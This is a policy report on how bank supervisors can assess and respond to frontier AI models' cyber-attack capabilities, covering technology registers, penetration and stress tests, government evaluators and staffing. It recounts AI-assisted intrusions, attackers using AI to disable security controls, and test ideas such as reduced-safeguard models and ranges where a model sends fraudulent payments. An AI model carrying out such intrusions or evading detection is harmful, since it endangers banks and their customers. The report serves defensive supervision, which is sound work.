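| Time exposed | 12 hours | 9.5 days |
| Chance of a break-in | 1% | 17.5% |
| Outage if it happens | 4 hours | 72 hours |
| Expected outage (chance × length) | 2.4 minutes | 12.6 hours |

The expected outage is about 300 times as long at Bank B as at Bank A, although the model is the same. If the next model needs only six hours to build the exploit, Bank A's exposure grows by half, to 18 hours, while Bank B's grows by less than 3%. A supervisor worried about Bank B would therefore learn more by phoning the bank's supplier than by reading the next set of test results.

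The 2% is the weak point in this calculation because nobody has a good figure for it. Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting their model to real data as the central open problem. Supervisors can use arithmetic like this to decide which banks to worry about first, but not to predict how many will suffer a breach.

### What supervisors know about banks' technology

Supervisors already hold some of the data they need, but they collected most of it for other purposes.

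| What the supervisor needs to know | Where it can look now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks run the affected software | Registers of technology contracts | Software versions, open-source components, many suppliers' suppliers |
| How fast they patch | Questionnaires and inspections | Up-to-date figures that someone other than the bank has checked |
| Whether they would notice an intruder | Penetration tests | Results for most banks in any given year |
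| How fast they could recover | Recovery targets and stress tests | Recovery times measured in a realistic attack |

In the EU, the best starting point is the register that DORA requires. In it, each firm lists its contracts for technology services, with the supplier, the type of service and the business function the service supports. The firm also states how quickly it aims to restore that function after a disruption. Authorities collect the registers, so they can look up a supplier and see which firms use it.

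But a contract register omits software that firms use without a contract. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component for keeping activity logs that programmers had built into thousands of products. Many companies did not know they were running it. A register would have listed the makers of some of those products but not the component inside them. Firms also only have to list subcontractors that support a critical or important function, and the chain of subcontractors can extend well beyond the last company they know about. These omissions create the gaps that the ESRB warned of.

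Banks could fill part of the gap by asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. A supervisor could then search the lists for the component itself. The lists would need frequent updating. A complete set from every bank would also help an attacker find targets, so it may be safer for banks to keep their own lists and answer questions about them.

The registers also contain mistakes. When the European supervisory authorities ran a trial in 2024 with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks. About half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably easy to fix, and firms have had practice since. But even a small error can matter, because if two banks enter the same supplier under different company codes, a search for one code will miss the other bank.

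Public data on patching are a poor guide to any one bank. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list, compared with 38% a year earlier. Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen or misused credentials, which makes patching speed more important than it used to be. These figures cover organisations of all kinds, and banks may well do better. The FCA looked at several financial firms and concluded that people were discovering vulnerabilities faster than the firms could respond, but this doesn't show a supervisor how many days a particular bank takes to patch.

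The ECB's annual IT Risk Questionnaire could help, but the ECB has postponed the 2026 round from September to February 2027. If the previous round took place in September 2025, the gap between rounds will be 17 months, a period in which Anthropic and OpenAI have released at least half a dozen relevant models. The ECB had a reasonable motive for the delay, since the staff who fill in the questionnaire may be the ones who should be patching systems.

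### Indicators designed for a different question

The FSB's October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, suggests that authorities assess dependence on AI suppliers by looking at how critical a service is, how many firms rely on the same provider, and how easily they could replace it. These indicators would help supervisors work out what happens to a bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT if the service stops working, but would do little to help them judge whether an attacker using Claude could get into the bank.

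Few authorities were collecting even this sort of information. The best evidence is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey of 130 central banks and other financial authorities, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026 and published in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the 120 that answered the questions about data, 24% collected data on how financial firms were adopting AI, another 34% planned to start within two years, and 43% had no such plans.

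In the survey, 57% of authorities named attacks using AI among their top concerns, but only 13% collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defences. Most of the authorities that worried about these attacks were therefore not collecting data on them. For dependence on outside AI suppliers, 43% were concerned and 18% collected data.

Supervisors may know more than this survey suggests. An authority that collects nothing about AI may still have detailed records of its banks' patching, backups and outages, which matter just as much when the attacker uses AI. Participation was also voluntary, 61% of the authorities were in emerging and developing economies, and only two were in North America, so the 24% is not a reliable estimate for major bank supervisors. Because the survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos, some authorities have probably changed their plans.

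In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the three biggest cloud providers served more than 80% of financial firms, but 39% of traditional institutions still relied on machines on their own premises or on local cloud services. Supervisors can therefore settle a question for many banks at once by calling a large cloud provider, but they still have to ask about the machines that banks run themselves.

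### Hiring people to attack the bank

Threat-led penetration testing is the most realistic way to find out whether a bank would notice an intruder. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014, and the ECB and national central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. DORA now requires firms chosen by the authorities to be tested this way at least every three years.

First, a specialist company studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes scenarios. A team of testers then attacks the bank's live systems, for at least 12 weeks under the DORA rules. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the test together, and the bank has to fix what went wrong.

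CBEST tests include a security team that tries to stop the attacker, which AISI's ranges lack. In their annual anonymous summaries of CBEST findings, the UK authorities repeatedly report basic weaknesses such as unpatched systems, weak passwords and excessive access rights.

The scenarios would have to change to represent an attacker with AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. According to Crisanto and colleagues, these tools let one person analyse data from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team. The attacker still chose the targets and sometimes worked by hand, and ordinary precautions could have closed many of the security holes. Testers could imitate this attack by having one person target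 dozens of a bank's systems at once, to see whether the defenders can cope with so many alerts.

Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking could also help test designers. Anthropic matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques that designers often use. The most common use of AI was to disable or weaken security controls, and attackers' use of AI after breaking into a system was growing. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so skilled attackers may behave differently. The catalogue also has no entry for an AI agent that plans and runs a whole attack, so a designer who worked through it technique by technique could miss the most worrying case.

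The testers should also have a frontier model, preferably with its safeguards reduced. One team with the model and another without it could attack identical copies of a bank's network. If the first team gets in after two days and the second after nine, the difference is some evidence of what the model adds, though the first team may have been more skilled. Repeating the exercise at several banks and switching the model between teams would help to separate the model's effect from the teams' skill.

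It is safer to start with copies, because a test on a live payment system could lead to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. In tests on live systems, testers can keep a person in control of every risky step, but this makes the simulated attacker slower than a real one.

It would also help if the testers skipped the break-in and started with an ordinary employee's login. They could then spend their 12 weeks finding out how far they can go before someone stops them. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the ECB's chief supervisor to bank chief executives, recommends assuming that attackers will get past a bank's outer defences.

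A test every three years is too infrequent to keep up with the models. With a new model every two to three months, 12 to 18 appear between tests. The findings about the bank's staff and procedures remain useful, but those about the attacker quickly go out of date. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has set up a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take much less time than full reviews. They are less thorough, but an inspector can visit a bank while the model that caused the concern is still current.

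No authority appears to have published results from a threat-led test in which the attackers used a frontier model. Hong Kong may be the closest to changing its tests, since its monetary authority is working with banks on a new testing framework. However, the framework aims to improve how banks respond and recover, and its published description does not mention giving testers a frontier model.

### Stress tests and rehearsals

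A cyber stress test assumes that an attack has succeeded. In the ECB's 2024 test, the attack got past all preventive measures and damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB sent 109 banks questionnaires about how they would respond and recover. It examined 28 of them more closely, with an actual recovery test and a visit from supervisors.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It published no results for individual banks and did not use the test to raise capital guidance. Two years later, Buch was still urging banks to fix the test's open findings.

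The Bank of England's 2022 test, which involved corrupted data in retail payments, exposed an awkward choice for a bank that has promised to make payments by the end of the day. If the bank does not trust its records, resuming payments on time could spread errors to other banks, so missing the deadline may sometimes be safer. This is true whether or not the attacker used AI.

Because these tests assume that the bank's defences have already failed, they need less updating for frontier models than a penetration test does. The main change should be to simulate an attack on many banks at once. Suppose a flaw in a common product lets attackers into 20 banks, and the country has five companies that specialise in cleaning up after break-ins, each able to handle two banks at a time. Ten banks would have to wait. Yet all 20 would pass if they were tested separately, because each would have a contract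 with one of those companies.

A new test could also have the attacker return through a different flaw two days after the bank restores its systems. This second attack could expose weaknesses that a single attack would not, because the bank may have used up its clean backups or exhausted its staff while recovering from the first.

Sector exercises test whether people in different organisations can work together. In April 2024 the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on financial infrastructure and firms in all seven, with 23 financial authorities taking part. Such exercises show whether officials know whom to call and agree on what to tell the public, but not whether an attacker could get in.

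An exercise for the current threat might give officials four hours instead of two days to decide whether to disconnect a supplier, and withhold the attacker's identity throughout. Buch suggests that banks practise for very fast attacks, widespread break-ins through zero-days, and failures of suppliers or cloud services. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged banks to include AI-driven attacks in their resilience programmes. Neither authority appears to have published results from such exercises.

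### Building a simulated bank

None of the ranges that AISI has described publicly represents a bank, and they have fewer users, files and machines than a real company.

A useful banking range would have an old system for customer accounts, a newer mobile app connected to it, a gateway to the national payment system, and a supplier with remote access. It would also need normal traffic, because an attacker is easier to spot on a quiet network. The model could be asked to send a fraudulent payment that passes the usual checks, or to corrupt the accounts without anyone noticing until the next day. AISI could run each model once with security staff and once without, and report both results.

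NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs a large annual exercise, Locked Shields, in which national teams defend simulated networks against human attackers. In 2022 the organisers added a central bank's systems for managing reserves and sending financial messages. Someone could adapt such a simulation to test AI models. Designing it would require details about real banks that supervisors cannot freely share, but several banks could contribute disguised versions of their set-ups. No authority appears to have published tests of a frontier model on such a simulation.

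### The ECB's request for action plans

On 7 July, Buch told banks on the ECB's behalf to submit an action plan by 31 October, with measures, resources, people responsible and dates. In the short term, banks were to protect internet-facing systems, patch faster, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers were prepared. In the longer term, they were to replace obsolete technology, separate parts of their networks and improve recovery.

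The ECB sent the request to the 110 banks it supervises directly and planned no penalties for those that failed to comply, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). The ECB can still compare the plans and intervene where it finds gaps. In August the European supervisory authorities told all firms under DORA, not only large banks, to set up oversight of AI-assisted incidents "without delay", according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*.

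The Bank of England chose a looser approach. Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said, "It's not about issuing edicts" (CNA, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). He preferred to bring firms together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. The ECB's method has an advantage for measuring readiness across a whole sector, because every bank answers questions on the same subjects by the same date. A meeting may produce franker answers, but only from the people who attend.

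Banks had some influence on the terms. After a meeting with the ECB in May, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which lobbies for large banks, welcomed the ECB's offer to consider temporary relief from other regulatory work. The ECB then delayed the questionnaire and said it might adjust inspections case by case. This was sensible if banks used the time for patching, but it left the ECB with less information of its own.

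The ECB does not appear to have published any findings from the plans. On 1 December Buch told members of the European Parliament that the ECB would share good practices with banks after reviewing the plans, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة*. She was speaking a month after the deadline, so the absence of results is not surprising. She also said that attacks on euro area banks had increased a lot over the past year.

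The ECB's annual review of banks, published on 19 November, found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The 92% figure doesn't help a supervisor decide which banks to examine first, because it covers almost all of them. The number of serious deficiencies at each bank, and how long they have gone unfixed, would be more useful.

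The review came out 19 days after the deadline for the plans, so it probably contains little information about them. According to Reuters' *EZB* (2026), the ECB imposed new qualitative measures, which are orders to fix particular problems, on 78 banks in 2026, and the number of new measures fell by about half from 2025. Banks may have improved, or the ECB may have issued fewer orders for other reasons, such as to ease banks' workload. The measures also cover lending and governance, so the fall does not show that cyber security improved.

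Even when the ECB publishes its analysis, a bank's plan will only show what the bank intends to do. If a bank promises to patch critical flaws within three days, the supervisor still has to check how long it took to patch the last 20. Plans with dates and named people make it easier to check in 2027 whether banks did what they promised.

### A worked case, from release to the end of the quarter

A hypothetical supervisor is responsible for 100 banks. On a Monday morning, a developer releases a new model and reports that, during testing, the model found and exploited a serious flaw in a file-transfer program. The program's vendor publishes a patch the same morning.

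On the first day, the supervisor asks the developer which versions of the program the exploit worked on, whether standard protections were switched on, and whether anyone else had access to the model before release. If the exploit worked only with protections off, banks that keep them on have more time to respond. The supervisor also asks whether the public version of the model refuses to build the exploit. A refusal is only partly reassuring, because the patch is public and an attacker can study it with a different model.

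At the same time, staff search the contract registers and find 38 banks that use the vendor. They also call the payment system's operator, because the payment system matters more than any single bank, and learn that the operator does not use the program. By evening the supervisor can warn the 38 banks and rule out a direct attack on the payment system through this flaw, but it can't yet say how many banks are exposed.

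The most likely mistake on Monday is to count the same evidence more than once. AISI might report that it has also seen the model exploit the file-transfer program, and a security company might publish a third account. If all three describe the same flaw, the supervisor has good confirmation of one flaw.

**The first week.** The supervisor sends all 100 banks a short list of questions:

- Do you or your suppliers run this program, and which version?
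- Can anyone reach it from the internet?
- When did you install the patch, and what evidence do you have?
- Which services would stop if you had to switch it off?

The answers show that six of the 38 banks stopped using the program last year, so their register entries were out of date. Another 21 banks use it through a supplier that the registers didn't connect to the vendor, which brings the true total to 53.

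On Wednesday the vendor announces that 95% of its customers have patched, but it has counted everyone who downloaded the patch, whether or not they installed it. The banks' own records show that 37 of the 53 banks have installed it and 16 have not. A supervisor who applied the vendor's figure to the 53 banks would have expected about three to be exposed and missed the other 13.

Eleven of the 16 banks turn out to be waiting for the same service provider, so the supervisor only has to follow up with that provider and the five other banks. This makes the work easier, but the risk is more concentrated than it would be with 16 separate problems. If each of the six has a 5% chance of a break-in, the expected number of affected banks is still 0.8, but there is a 5% chance that the provider's 11 banks are all affected at once. Those 11 handle 22% of the country's retail payments, so the supervisor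 calls the provider and tells the central bank.

**The first quarter.** The provider installs the patch on the ninth day. This closes the hole but does not remove anyone who got in earlier, so the supervisor asks the provider and the 11 banks to search their records for all nine days. How reassuring a clean search would be depends on how good the records are. It would mean very little if the provider had kept only three days of them.

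The supervisor also picks three of the banks for a recovery test. According to the register, each aims to restore payments within four hours, but the slowest takes 30 hours in the test. The supervisor's main worry is now recovery rather than patching, so it orders that bank to improve its backups and asks the other 97 when they last tried a full restoration. It can also discuss with the central bank what customers would do during 30 hours without payments. In November the ECB said that preparations should include telling people to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack hit their bank, CNA reported.

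In the tenth week, the developer releases another model. The answers about the old model's capabilities are now out of date, so the supervisor has to ask the developer and AISI again. The list of who runs what is only two months old and needs just a quick check. The 30-hour recovery time remains valid until the bank shows that it can recover faster. The supervisor should keep a date beside each figure, because a summary that mixes a new model's test scores with last year's patching times will look more current than it is.

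## Who should do the assessing, and with what staff

When a developer releases a new model, someone has to test it, spot flaws in the tests, and explain the results to bank supervisors. Few people can do all of this, and AI developers pay far more than governments for those who can do the testing.

### The skills and who has them

The work needs four kinds of expertise:

- **Model evaluation.** An evaluator builds the harness, which is the set of tools, data and controls that lets a model work on a task. They also have to recognise when a poor score is the harness's fault.
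- **Offensive security.** Someone who has broken into networks for a living can build a realistic target and tell a new kind of attack from a lucky shortcut.
- **Banking and payment systems.** A specialist knows which old program a payment depends on and what happens if it stops at four in the afternoon.
- **Statistics.** A statistician works out how many runs a test needs and whether two models really differ.

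Supervisors already employ people with the third skill, and central banks have plenty of statisticians. Evaluators and hackers are harder to hire, because developers and security companies also recruit them.

A supervisor without an evaluator can easily underestimate a model. On 2 September the FCA published a review of how firms were using and testing frontier models, and the Bank of England published an article on building harnesses. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) reports that firms said the value they got from a model depended more on what they had built around it than on the model itself. An official who tries a new model in an ordinary chat window could therefore miss most of what it can do.

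### Numbers and pay

About 30 people oversee the 19 technology companies on the DORA list, or fewer than two per company. Their job is to check how those companies manage risk, so fewer than 30 of them could test a frontier model.

After a newspaper article called the Bank of England's own cyber defences primitive, Bailey said that the Bank "has the right investment, expertise and capabilities", according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*. Protecting a central bank's network is a different job from measuring what a new model can do. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that authorities will need to invest in supervisory expertise to keep up.

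Hiring was difficult before Mythos. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24. The Bank of England sets its own pay, so it may recruit more easily than a ministry, but it is looking for many of the same people.

AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers and engineers roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco commonly started at around $300,000 (£229,000 at the exchange rate of late November 2026), plus shares. The top of AISI's range was more than a third below the bottom of Anthropic's. Salaries in London are lower than in San Francisco, so the gap may be smaller for someone who wants to stay in Britain. AISI has hired well despite the gap, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI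 and Google DeepMind. A government evaluator can offer researchers early access to several companies' models, which no single developer can.

Specialists inside a supervisor also have other work. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) lists what the Bank of England has taken on: an update to its CBEST penetration tests, a December exercise on how authorities would handle several AI-related incidents at once, a consultation on cyber risk that runs until 26 February 2027, and a stress test with a frontier AI scenario later in 2027. If the Bank had ten people who understood both frontier models and bank networks, an evaluation that occupied four of them for a month would delay some of this work.

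AI can do some of the work, especially the reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 55 million words, which one person would need around 3,650 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read. Much of it is computer output that nobody needs to read closely, but someone has to find the parts that matter. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events after its break-in, and Crisanto and colleagues say this took hours rather than days. Staff should still read a random sample themselves, because the model may miss things.

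### Four ways to organise the work

| | Who tests | Agreement with the developer | When | What the financial authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team inside the supervisor | Its own staff, or banks that report to it | A customer contract or controlled access | Usually after release | Its own results and the banks' |
| National evaluator | Government specialists | Voluntary | Often before release | The published report, and whatever else the evaluator may share |
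| Pooled international body | Evaluators from several countries | Each developer's consent, unless anyone can download the model | Before release if the developer agrees | Shared findings, perhaps without sensitive details |
| Auditor or contractor | A private company or research group | A contract, often with the developer itself | Whenever the contract allows | A public summary, or the full report if the authority is the client |

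### A team inside the supervisor

An in-house team can use what the supervisor already knows. If a test shows that a model is good at attacking a particular database, the team can find out which banks run that database and call them the same day. The team can also handle confidential details that a supervisor could not easily share with outsiders.

The Bank of England has built something close to this without doing all the testing itself. In July it set up the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings together the regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial firms that have access to advanced models. The firms try the models under their own agreements with developers and tell the forum what they learn. This gives the Bank evidence from real bank systems, which AISI does not have.

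The forum is also limited by its membership. Firms with access tend to be large, but a small lender with old software may be most at risk. Firms may be reluctant to describe their worst flaws in front of competitors and the regulator. And because the forum depends on firms that already have a model, it will usually learn about a dangerous one later than an evaluator with early access would.

A supervisor that tried to run the full set of tests itself would have to compete for evaluators and negotiate access with each developer. Most supervisors would do better to have a few people who can question an evaluator's results and repeat a test when something looks wrong.

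### Relying on a national evaluator

Britain has the best working example. In April AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, and within days of the announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". The Bank of England, the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC were due to discuss it with the industry the following week, according to City AM's *AI security officials warn on Anthropic model as Bank to hold meeting*. British officials could draw on a government test, while most European regulators had only Anthropic's account.

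AISI's public reports come out soon after the model does. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its findings on GPT-5.5 seven days after OpenAI released it. The Zero Energy results came about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model stays current for 75 days, two weeks is nearly a fifth of that. The Bank works closely with AISI and may get the findings sooner, but a foreign supervisor that relies on the published report has to wait.

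A national evaluator also has its own priorities. AISI studies threats to the whole country, and a bank supervisor cannot order it to build a simulated payment system. The Bank could pay for one, or send some of its payments specialists to AISI for six months to help design it. The specialists would return knowing how the tests work.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the order told agencies to negotiate voluntary access to the most capable models before release and to set up a classified process for deciding which models qualify. The Departments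 of Defense and Homeland Security are among the agencies in charge.

That arrangement may give the US government excellent information without helping bank examiners much. An examiner without security clearance cannot see a classified result, and one with clearance cannot explain it to the bank. The agencies could write a short unclassified version for bank supervisors that lists which kinds of system are at risk and how quickly banks should act.

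### The EU's planned evaluator

The EU has strong legal powers over developers but few evaluators of its own. In July, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission will invite bids to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which must cover cyber security. It expects the capacity to be running in 2027.

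The new body will test models and developers' safeguards, and warn of risks early. Its main link to regulation is the EU's code of practice, which also requires developers of the riskiest models to use qualified independent evaluators and give the AI Office any reports those evaluators produce. The new body would be a European evaluator that developers could choose. It will not certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

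Those reports would still not reach the ECB automatically. The Commission could fix this when it sets up the body, for example by requiring a version for financial authorities within a week of each test. That would be much easier to arrange before the first contract is signed than afterwards.

The Commission also plans a separate testing platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, with a target date of late 2026. Organisations will arrange their own access to a model, pay their own costs and test the model on tasks such as finding flaws or responding to an attack. ENISA will combine the results. The platform is for learning how to use AI in cyber defence, which the Commission says takes different skills and resources from judging a model's risks. But it may help financial supervisors sooner than the evaluator will, because the plan includes sectoral authorities and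 simulated critical infrastructure. A bank could contribute a simulated payment system for several others to use.

### Sharing one team between countries

The case for pooling assessments is that a model has the same capabilities in every country, so there is little point in each country measuring them separately.

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six specialists four weeks, and developers release six models a year that warrant one. That makes 144 person-weeks of work. If each specialist works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tests, an authority would need seven specialists. Twenty authorities working separately would need 140. If they shared one team of seven and each kept two people to apply the results to the banks they supervise, they would need 47. They could triple the shared team and still need only 61.

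The numbers are invented, but there would still be a saving if they were fairly different. The drawback is that one mistake would mislead all 20 authorities. Even AISI misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, so it would be worth using part of the saving to pay for a second team.

Part of an international system already exists. AISI coordinates a network of government evaluators, and the EU's AI Office has committed to taking part, according to The Record. AISI and CAISI could share their work on Kimi K3 freely because anyone can download that model. The developer of a closed model may have agreed to let one government test it without agreeing to let that government share the results with 19 others.

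Governments also have reasons to withhold information about threats. A newly discovered flaw is useful to an intelligence agency, and Aldasoro and colleagues accept that geopolitics may limit what countries share. They suggest making information-sharing more timely, more reciprocal and better protected by law, and encouraging operators of major payment and clearing systems to help test models before release. The operators would be especially useful because they know their systems better than any evaluator does.

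The FSB is a poor candidate to run the tests because it has almost no evaluators, but it could help supervisors interpret the results. In April 2025 it published a common format for reporting cyber incidents at financial firms. A similar one-page format for model tests could record the version, the safeguards, the computing budget, the number of runs and whether the target had defenders. Supervisors in different countries would then be less likely to draw different conclusions from the same test.

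### Auditors and contractors

An authority can get scarce skills most quickly by hiring outsiders, whom it pays only when it needs them. AISI itself brought in SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack happened.

Who hires the evaluator matters most. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and, to its credit, reported some unflattering results, such as the model's lack of progress at evading detection. But a company that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to keep the developer happy, and readers cannot see what it agreed to leave out. The European Commission plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the code of practice. These could include a limit on how much of an evaluator's income comes from one developer.

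Bank supervisors have dealt with the same problem before. In a CBEST test, the bank hires the testers, but they must come from approved companies and the authorities oversee the scope. British regulators can also require a bank to pay for an independent expert's report, and can choose the expert. Under both arrangements, the bank pays for the assessment without controlling it. Authorities could ask developers to accept similar terms, under which the authority picks the evaluator and receives the report on the same day as the developer.

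### Gold Eagle and Britain's resilience group

Two bodies that often come up in this debate bring together the people who have to deal with the results of model evaluations, but do not evaluate models themselves.

Gold Eagle, the US clearing house for software flaws, started on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the civilian cyber security agency, CISA, run it with companies that volunteer. It collects reports of flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and helps get patches out. It also aims to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, according to the White House (2026). This could save a bank's staff a lot of work, because they would get one checked and ranked list instead of many overlapping reports.

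Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. When it launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Banks have a particular reason to hesitate. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a cyber security lawyer told Pape (2026) that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by submitting their flaws. The main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

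Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank regulators might eventually expect banks to take part, or at least to consider what the clearing house sends out. A bank could then face questions whether or not it joins. American aviation addressed a similar problem by having pilots report safety mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the regulator. Gold Eagle could remove banks' names before bank supervisors see the reports. Supervisors could not then follow up with a particular bank, but they would see far more flaws.

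Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) is older and closer to the banks. A Bank of England director and a UK Finance director co-chair it. Crisanto and colleagues list its intended members as at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four market infrastructure operators and two insurers, along with the Bank, the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC. In June its AI taskforce published voluntary guidance, advising firms to expect to fix flaws in days or sometimes hours, rather than weeks. In October the group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider.

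CMORG can very quickly warn the people who run Britain's main financial firms, but it is worse at producing frank assessments. James reports in *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group* that CMORG's two chairs announced in April that the industry "is prepared for these developments". British banks did not yet have Mythos, so they could not have tried it on their own systems. By September the FCA had found that people were discovering flaws faster than firms could respond. The chairs may have meant to calm the public, but a supervisor should not jointly issue an assessment of the industry with the industry's own trade body.

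Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have set up similar groups for AI-related cyber risk. Singapore's group also pairs the supervisor with the banks' association. These groups should be fine for exchanging warnings, as long as someone else judges whether the banks are ready.

### Who pays, who lends staff and who grants access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not sell its tests, but it still faces some pressure. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to assess. In April the government was also hoping that Anthropic would expand in Britain, and a minister who wants a company's investment could find a critical report on its model inconvenient.

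The pressure probably affects some findings more than others. A developer may welcome a report that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, because that is good publicity, but a report that users can get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon has no such benefit. To judge whether an evaluator has become too friendly with developers, a financial supervisor should look at how often the evaluator publishes bad news about safeguards and how long it takes to do so after finding a problem.

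Evaluators could make this easier to check by stating in each report when they asked for access, when they got it and what changes the developer requested. Readers should know if a developer gave one evaluator three weeks and another three days. Evaluators can also protect themselves by testing several companies' models, so that they depend less on any one company.

Staff on loan from developers know how to get the best out of a model and could start work within weeks. But someone who will return to OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on OpenAI and perhaps hard on Anthropic, and may also learn confidential details about banks. It is safest to have loaned staff build tools and train others. They should not test their own employer's models or its competitors', or decide what to publish.

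People who have left a developer for good raise fewer problems, though many will own shares. Anthropic listed in November, so its former staff may hold shares that they can eventually sell. An authority can require them to sell those shares or keep them away from work on Anthropic. It should also set a waiting period for its own staff who leave to join a developer, since the hope of a much better-paid job can influence them while they still work for the authority. A long waiting period would put off some good recruits, so a few months may be a reasonable compromise.

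### Countries with neither a developer nor an evaluator

Most countries cannot build their own AISI, and their banks often get new models late. Australia's bank supervisor, APRA, calls this a sovereign access risk, because a foreign government's decision can disrupt a service that a local bank depends on. APRA did not need to test a model to identify this risk, nor did the South African Reserve Bank need to test one to send its industry guidance that stresses continuous monitoring and the role of bank boards.

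A small supervisor may be able to learn a lot from the supervisor in the country where its banks' owners are based. For example, Australian groups own New Zealand's four largest banks, and Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they find. New Zealand's central bank could ask APRA what the parent companies have found and whether the New Zealand subsidiaries run the same software. This works less well for locally owned banks, which are often smaller and have no parent company abroad.

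Another option is to join the international network of government evaluators, which had Kenya and Singapore among its ten founding members in 2024. A country that cannot lead a test can contribute a task based on its own systems. Kenya, for instance, could contribute a useful task based on its mobile payments, which an evaluator in London or Washington might not think of. Aldasoro and colleagues also suggest that international initiatives could develop AI tools for resilience and help countries with fewer resources use them.

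Small EU countries may benefit from the access guidelines that the Commission planned to publish by the end of 2026. These are meant to set out how developers should choose which European organisations get a restricted model, and what the EU should do if a company or foreign government cuts off access. But the guidelines do not oblige developers to grant access, so a bank in a small country could meet every criterion and still not get the model. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly.

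Almost any central bank could test open-weight models. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Ten attempts at a long simulated attack with each of five models would cost $2,500–5,000 at the prices Aldasoro and colleagues give for the cheapest models. Hiring someone who can set up the tests would cost far more. A small supervisor that can afford only one specialist may do better to hire someone who can read AISI's reports critically and knows how the country's payment system works.

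## Whether knowing more about models would change what supervisors should do

A supervisor that tests models and hires people to interpret the results has less money and fewer staff for inspecting banks. Testing is worthwhile only if the results could change what the supervisor does. Officials and researchers disagree about how often that happens, partly because they have different decisions in mind.

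### The same work whatever the model

A bank has to patch quickly, limit how far an intruder can get and restore its systems, whether the intruder uses Mythos, a cheaper model or no AI. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience in place but changes how fast and how intensively banks have to apply them. They reviewed authorities' responses in 11 jurisdictions and found that most were reinforcing existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

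Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, warned in a bulletin that Mythos Preview could build exploits "at machine speed". But it tied its guidance to three existing guidelines, on technology risk, operational resilience and suppliers, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

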